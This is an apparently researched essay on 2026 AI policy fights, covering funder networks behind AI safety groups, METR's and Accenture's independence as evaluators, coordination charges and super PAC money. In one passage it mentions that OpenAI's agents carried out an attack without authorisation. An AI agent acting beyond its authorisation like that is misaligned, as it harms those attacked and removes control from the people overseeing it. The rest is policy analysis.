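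That would help Anthropic whether or not Amodei intended it. The American Conservative asked whether open models were the real target. Its best evidence was its report that Hugging Face could not use Claude to analyse the attack on its systems, because Claude's safeguards block many questions about cybersecurity, and so turned to GLM, an open Chinese model. Vance similarly complained that some companies could not get defensive tools. Attackers can download an open model too, so the example doesn't show that open release makes the world safer overall, but a rule that didn't account for defenders would have a serious drawback.

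Amodei has publicly expressed concern about open release since his 2023 Senate testimony. Limits on open release would also clearly benefit Anthropic commercially, particularly alongside the tighter controls on chip exports to China that he supports. Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek, the open models that the magazine names as Anthropic's challengers, all come from Chinese companies, which need chips to train new models.

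An American law would bind American developers more firmly than Chinese ones. If it stopped American companies from publishing their best models while Chinese companies kept publishing theirs, American start-ups that build on open models might come to depend on Chinese suppliers, which neither Sacks nor Amodei wants. The rules would not cover models well below the frontier, so most current uses of open models could continue. Congress would still have to decide whether publishing a model's weights counts as failing the security standard, and that decision would matter more to open developers than the rest of the bill.

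## Shared funders and the charge of a coordinated campaign

Amodei's plan to pace the frontier depends on outside evaluators, so his critics asked who pays them. Critics had been asking this about safety researchers and lobbyists since 2023. They repeatedly found the same few donors, several of them effective altruists, and some concluded that one network was running a campaign through groups that only looked independent.

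### How the charge grew

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI policy fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies through the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Two months later Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had given RAND more than $15 million that year and that RAND had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that RAND's head, Jason Matheny, had told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action". Horizon's co-founder and one of its directors had both worked at a Georgetown University centre that Matheny founded.

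Open Philanthropy therefore had influence in Washington, through people who knew one another. But it published its grants, and outside groups often pay for congressional fellows. Politico reported the same winter that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to fund another group of AI fellows in Congress. The money doesn't seem to have bought RAND's conclusions, since RAND researchers reported a month after the second article that chatbots gave would-be bioweapons planners no significant help. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, an article from that period, made a different complaint, describing an army of effective altruists in the capital and remarking that few things are as unsettling there as an interest group that truly believes it is good.

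In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz asked the Justice Department about foreign influence on American AI policy. He suggested that the Centre for the Governance of AI, the British group whose paper on open models 1a3orn had checked, might have needed to register as a foreign agent. The grants 1a3orn had traced to the Centre came from an American funder, so they were not evidence of foreign money.

In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, asking about their funding and communications. OpenAI's Jason Kwon said that several groups had opposed the company's restructuring soon after Musk sued, which raised the question of who was funding them. One of the groups, Encode, had filed a brief on Musk's side and is funded by the Future of Life Institute, to which Musk gave $10 million in 2015. However, a gift made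 ten years earlier is thin evidence that he was directing Encode in 2025, and Encode denied taking his money. Safety groups called OpenAI's allegations, and those David Sacks made that week, an attempt to intimidate critics (Zeff 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). Answering even a justified subpoena takes a small nonprofit time and money.

Sacks called the alleged network the "Doomer Industrial Complex". In September 2026 the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and a memo criticizing the movement circulated in the White House. Axios reported that the memo called effective altruism alarmist, globalist and cultish, according to Yáñez-Richards of the news agency EFE. Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that the memo also accused the movement of preferring "shrimp over families".

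Some effective altruists count animal suffering and argue that people farm so many shrimp that even a small weight for each adds up to a great deal. The blogger DataRepublican, who set out to map the network that month, connected this reasoning to AI. She argued that people who multiply probabilities by outcomes will let any non-zero chance of extinction outweigh everything else, and will therefore excuse coercion to prevent it.

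That is a fair objection to someone who puts the risk at one in a billion. But many of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put it at 10 per cent or more, and worrying about a risk that high doesn't require an unusual moral theory. The objection also predicts what effective altruists might do without showing that they did it. Critics can point to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency fraudster who financed much of the movement. *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, a New Republic article that attacks the movement from the left for flattering the rich, says he admitted to a journalist that his altruism was partly a cover. He is a clear case of opportunism by a donor, and he deceived many of the people he funded.

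Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that for many years global health has received much more of the movement's money than AI has. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement, cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the donations it has directed will save more than 340,000 lives. These claims make it unlikely that effective altruism exists as a cover for AI regulation, though both men are defending their own movement and neither claim shows whether its views on AI are right.

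### The donors and their grantees

Most of the links that critics draw run through a few donors, who publish their grants or list the groups they support.

| Funder | Main source of its money | Some recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until 2025) | Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna | RAND, Horizon, Redwood Research, the Forecasting Research Institute, the Center for AI Safety, SecureBio |
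| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype | METR, Redwood Research, Encode |
| Future of Life Institute | A 2021 gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum | Redwood Research, Encode |
| Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds | Many donors | METR |

Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, which gives them a financial interest relevant to the charge. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021. Some groups in the table therefore depend partly on funding from people who grew richer as Anthropic grew.

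When groups share a donor, the donor may have chosen them because they already agreed with it, paid them to change their minds, or told them what to do. To show that a grant changed a group's mind, a critic needs evidence that the group's position changed after the money arrived. To show that the donor directed a group, a critic needs evidence of instructions, shared drafts or punishment for dissent. The public record mostly supports the first explanation. Open Philanthropy funded researchers who doubted that AI adds much to biological risk as well as others who feared it does, and safety advocates split over the Great American AI Act.

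Funding groups that already agree with the donor still distorts public debate, because it makes one opinion look like several. If a group is four times as likely to endorse a claim when it is true as when it is false, five independent endorsements multiply the odds of the claim by 4⁵, or 1,024. If all five groups are repeating one study, their endorsements together multiply the odds by only 4. Groups that share a donor usually fall somewhere between these extremes, so a legislator with five letters of support should ask how many of the signatories did their own research. The shared funding is not evidence that the groups are insincere, since a donor that chooses a group for its convictions does not change them.

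### METR's independence

METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named as a possible embedded evaluator, drew the fiercest version of the charge. Bass (2026) wrote on X on 14 September that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll". He argued that Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares worth more than $7 billion into his foundation, that the foundation finances the groups that fund METR, and that METR therefore cannot risk harming Anthropic. He added that the same money supports the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which funds reporting on AI and publishes the newsletter Transformer. In his view, the network was selling both the problem and its solution.

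"Payroll" is factually wrong. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. Its listed funders include the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from another group of donors. By August 2026, METR had raised $71 million in six months.

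Bass's figure for the shares is also a maximum. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which did not verify his claims, reports that Forbes estimated the donated stake at up to 0.8 per cent of Anthropic, which would be worth $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation. The latest available tax filing of Moskovitz's Good Ventures Foundation does not name Anthropic. Moskovitz has said that all his Anthropic shares are in his foundation and that he does not benefit from them personally. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, said that the shares did not go to his organisation.

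Even if Bass is right about the shares, the incentive they give METR is small. If a damning METR report cut Anthropic's value by 10 per cent, the stake would lose $770 million. If the foundation gave away 5 per cent of its assets each year and METR received 2 per cent of that, METR would lose about $770,000 a year, roughly 1 per cent of what it raised in those six months. The 5 and 2 per cent figures are invented, but the loss would be modest unless METR depends on the foundation far more than its list of donors suggests. A more direct financial link runs through Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic and is the main donor to the fund whose recommendations METR acknowledges.

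Personal ties are a more serious problem than money. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and METR began inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded. Christiano once shared a home with Amodei. Some METR staff came from Anthropic, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. The American Conservative says that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR, which links METR to the Amodei family through Karnofsky.

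METR has admitted part of this. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes its statement that some staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works in a research centre that also hosts laboratory staff. Gyges, who answers the title's question with a flat no, praises the candour but argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. He also objects that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can end its access whenever it likes. The point about staffing has support from Barnes, who told Business Insider that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

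*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the complaint to the whole field. It examines the AI Evaluator Forum, twelve organisations that had published an open letter asking companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators, and finds the same names recurring on boards and in earlier jobs. For example, one METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce, another evaluator. Few people know how to test these systems, so some overlap was inevitable, but a second opinion from within the Forum may still not be fully independent of the first.

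When Barnes, writing as elizabethbarnes on the Effective Altruism Forum, said that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", it was willing to accept limited donations from individual laboratory employees. It now refuses them, but it still depends on free use of the companies' models. A rule that let the government, rather than the company, decide when an evaluator leaves would address more of Gyges's objection than another change in METR's donors.

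### The Accenture contract

While critics argued about METR, which takes no money from Anthropic, Anthropic hired a paid evaluator. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI unit, Faculty, would test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. The American Conservative wrote that Anthropic was paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, but this misreads the announcement. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in "building capacity in this area", and Accenture describes its own share as investment in AI safety. Neither company's statement gives Accenture's fee.

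However, Anthropic pays for the work directly, as The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reported, while METR would cover its own costs. Accenture has another reason to please Anthropic. Since 2025 the two have had a commercial partnership to put Claude into the systems of Accenture's clients, according to ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026). A finding that Claude was unsafe would embarrass a firm that recommends it. Companies ordinarily pay their own financial auditors. Since 2002, American law has barred those auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, but no such rule yet covers AI evaluators.

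In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said that an evaluator should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first condition, though some of its donors have been shareholders. Whether it meets the second depends on how much weight one gives to its free use of models. Accenture's commercial relationship is harder to reconcile with the standard, although the contract is small beside Accenture's revenue of about $70 billion a year. Anthropic said it would prefer government or pooled funding in the long run. Such funding would remove the problem, so the preference is some evidence against the charge that Anthropic wants to control its evaluators.

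### The Stanford Review's timeline

In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published the most detailed account of an alleged coordinated campaign. It claimed to have evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. According to the article, the effort ran from the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack in July, through the employees' letter, METR's investigation of the attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, to Amodei's essay of 12 September. The article gets the sequence of events broadly right, but several of the links it draws between them are inaccurate.

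| Claim in the article | What the record shows |
|---|---|
| The employees' letter asked the government to slow AI development | It asked for ways to slow it, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet |
| Tallinn founded and leads both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute | He is the Fund's main donor, but only one of the Institute's five founders; the physicist Max Tegmark has long been its public leader |
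| Page Hedley, who runs the nonprofit Guidelight, has a link to Bankman-Fried's money through Longview Philanthropy | Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in 2022, and Hedley joined Longview in 2024 |
| Hedley's colleague Steven Adler worked for an institute founded by the "fellow effective altruist" Jason Crawford | Crawford promotes technological progress, and in 2021 he asked effective altruists online what divided their movement from his |
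| Two congressmen who introduced bills on 23 July had accepted donations from Anthropic | Companies cannot give directly to federal candidates, so such figures count employees and company committees |
| Altman, Musk and Hassabis all endorsed Amodei's essay | Altman and Musk agreed with its broad aim, not its whole plan |

The article uses the label "effective altruist" loosely. Its evidence includes marriages, former employers, grants, whom the head of Redwood Research used to date, and accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, where anyone can register. Some of the labels are fair. Barnes founded an effective altruism society at her university, and Hedley spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. But these facts are around ten years old. They show that the people knew one another long before July 2026, but not that anyone planned how to use an attack that OpenAI's agents carried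 out without authorisation.

The congressional dates fit ordinary preparation better than a coordinated campaign. Representative Ted Lieu introduced his bill only two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but Representative Jay Obernolte had already published a long draft AI law in June, and the article itself says that he introduced an amended version of an existing bill. METR and Redwood needed the cooperation of OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to investigate the attack, and they then described OpenAI's failures. An Anthropic campaign to embarrass OpenAI would therefore have needed OpenAI's help.

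The best evidence of planning concerns Coxon. The *Wall Street Journal* published an interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his resignation. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet the article says three accounts reposted him within 15 minutes, including those of Nathan Calvin of Encode and Daniel Kokotajlo. Someone had probably told them to expect the post, though they could have found it through the interview. Coxon clearly prepared the publicity with a newspaper, as many whistleblowers do. This shows that he planned one announcement, but not that Amodei knew of it or that the employees' letter and METR's report were part of the same plan.

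The Review overlooked a better link. Amodei hired Hedley at OpenAI in 2017, and Hedley then proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race. Guidelight and Encode gave organisational support to the employees' letter in July 2026, according to a published acknowledgement that the article quotes. Hedley thus helped the laboratories' employees ask for the coordination he had wanted for nine years. That is opportunism only in the mild sense that also fits Amodei's essay, because the new event served an old aim. The article suggests that the movement has "ultimate motives" beyond safety but names none, so it does not support the bait-and-switch charge, which requires a second aim.

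The Review's own connections show the weakness of its method. The investor Peter Thiel founded the newspaper in 1987, and Sacks edited it in the 1990s. By the article's standards, these facts would make the article part of Sacks's campaign against AI regulation, but they prove nothing about the students who wrote it.

### Ten thousand tweets

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, directed the charge of coordination at the critics of AI safety advocates. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and to identify dozens of accounts that had attacked the advocates. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, which included calling effective altruism a doomer cult, tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, and arguing that existing liability law makes new rules unnecessary. Versions of these arguments had long circulated,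 but he found that each rose sharply after Coxon's resignation.

Johnston traced much of the activity to an overlapping group of accounts with ties to the White House, Marc Andreessen's firm a16z, the All-In podcast and two political groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. He concluded that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets". He also reported that some of the busiest critics had no known ties to the industry and that a few came from the left, which weakens the idea that the critics were simply hired.

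His evidence has some of the same defects as the Stanford Review's. A resignation post with some 170 million views would prompt critics to respond at the same time even if nobody had organised them. He also chose accounts because they were promoting the attacks, so the sample cannot show what share of all criticism came from the industry. Neither the timing nor the ties show that anyone was paid. Similar wording is better evidence of coordination. In January, Johnston (2026), in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, had pointed to suspicious similarities in posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced chips from China, though even those might be the result of copying without payment.

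Johnston founded the Midas Project, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter behaviour by AI companies. It received one of OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025, so he has a grievance in addition to the cause he campaigns for. He acknowledged that well-funded groups were also spreading warnings about AI risk and deserved scepticism. The Stanford Review made no such concession about the other side.

### The accusers' money

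Sacks has the clearest conflict of interest among the accusers. While he was AI czar, government ethics rules required his venture firm to sell some, but not all, of its AI holdings. According to *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a *Wall Street Journal* report in Hindustan Times, the firm has stakes in many AI start-ups and in Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Some officials privately researched his businesses to see whether he could profit by blocking regulation, but the report does not say they found anything improper. It also says that in May he persuaded Trump to drop a planned order on longer government reviews of AI models, and that Trump later signed a weaker one.

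Other opponents of regulation were also protecting their businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Musk helped stall Demis Hassabis's plan for an industry-funded regulator, partly because they feared it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This is the regulatory capture argument, but their own companies would also have faced the new body's rules. Musk's opposition makes his public "Dario is right" look even weaker as a commitment. By the standard Bass applied to METR, none of these men could give an honest opinion about regulation. It makes more sense to check their arguments, as with Anthropic's.

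Both sides also finance election campaigns through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

| | Favours lighter or national rules | Favours stronger safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Main organisation | Leading the Future | Public First |
| Known large backers | a16z; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
| Associated super PACs | Think Big and others | Jobs and Democracy PAC and others |

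Leading the Future started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First the following February. Public First's co-founder Brad Carson also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, the nonprofit that organised the September letter to Senate leaders. These ties are much closer than those created by sharing a charitable donor, because Anthropic is directly funding political work that may benefit it. For critics seeking evidence that the company buys influence, this is a better place to start than METR. The Stanford Review was right to mention Adler's April donation to Jobs and Democracy PAC, but the donation shows only that he shared the committee's aims.

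Concern over hidden backers extends to the campaign's allies in both parties. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* traces Humans First, a group that courts Trump's supporters, to effective altruists, and reports an accusation that the safety movement hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". More than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to approve powerful models before release. The signatories could sincerely want that regardless of who started the group, but knowing who did would help them judge its motives.

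Super PACs must name their donors, but a nonprofit such as Public First can give to one without publicly listing its own. A voter who looks up Jobs and Democracy PAC may therefore find another organisation's name before Anthropic's. Voters who see only a group's advertisements may also not learn why it opposes a candidate. Leading the Future made Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, its first target when he ran for Congress, and said publicly that it opposed him over AI. Its affiliate's advertisements instead attacked him for his former work at Palantir and for that company's contracts with the immigration authorities.
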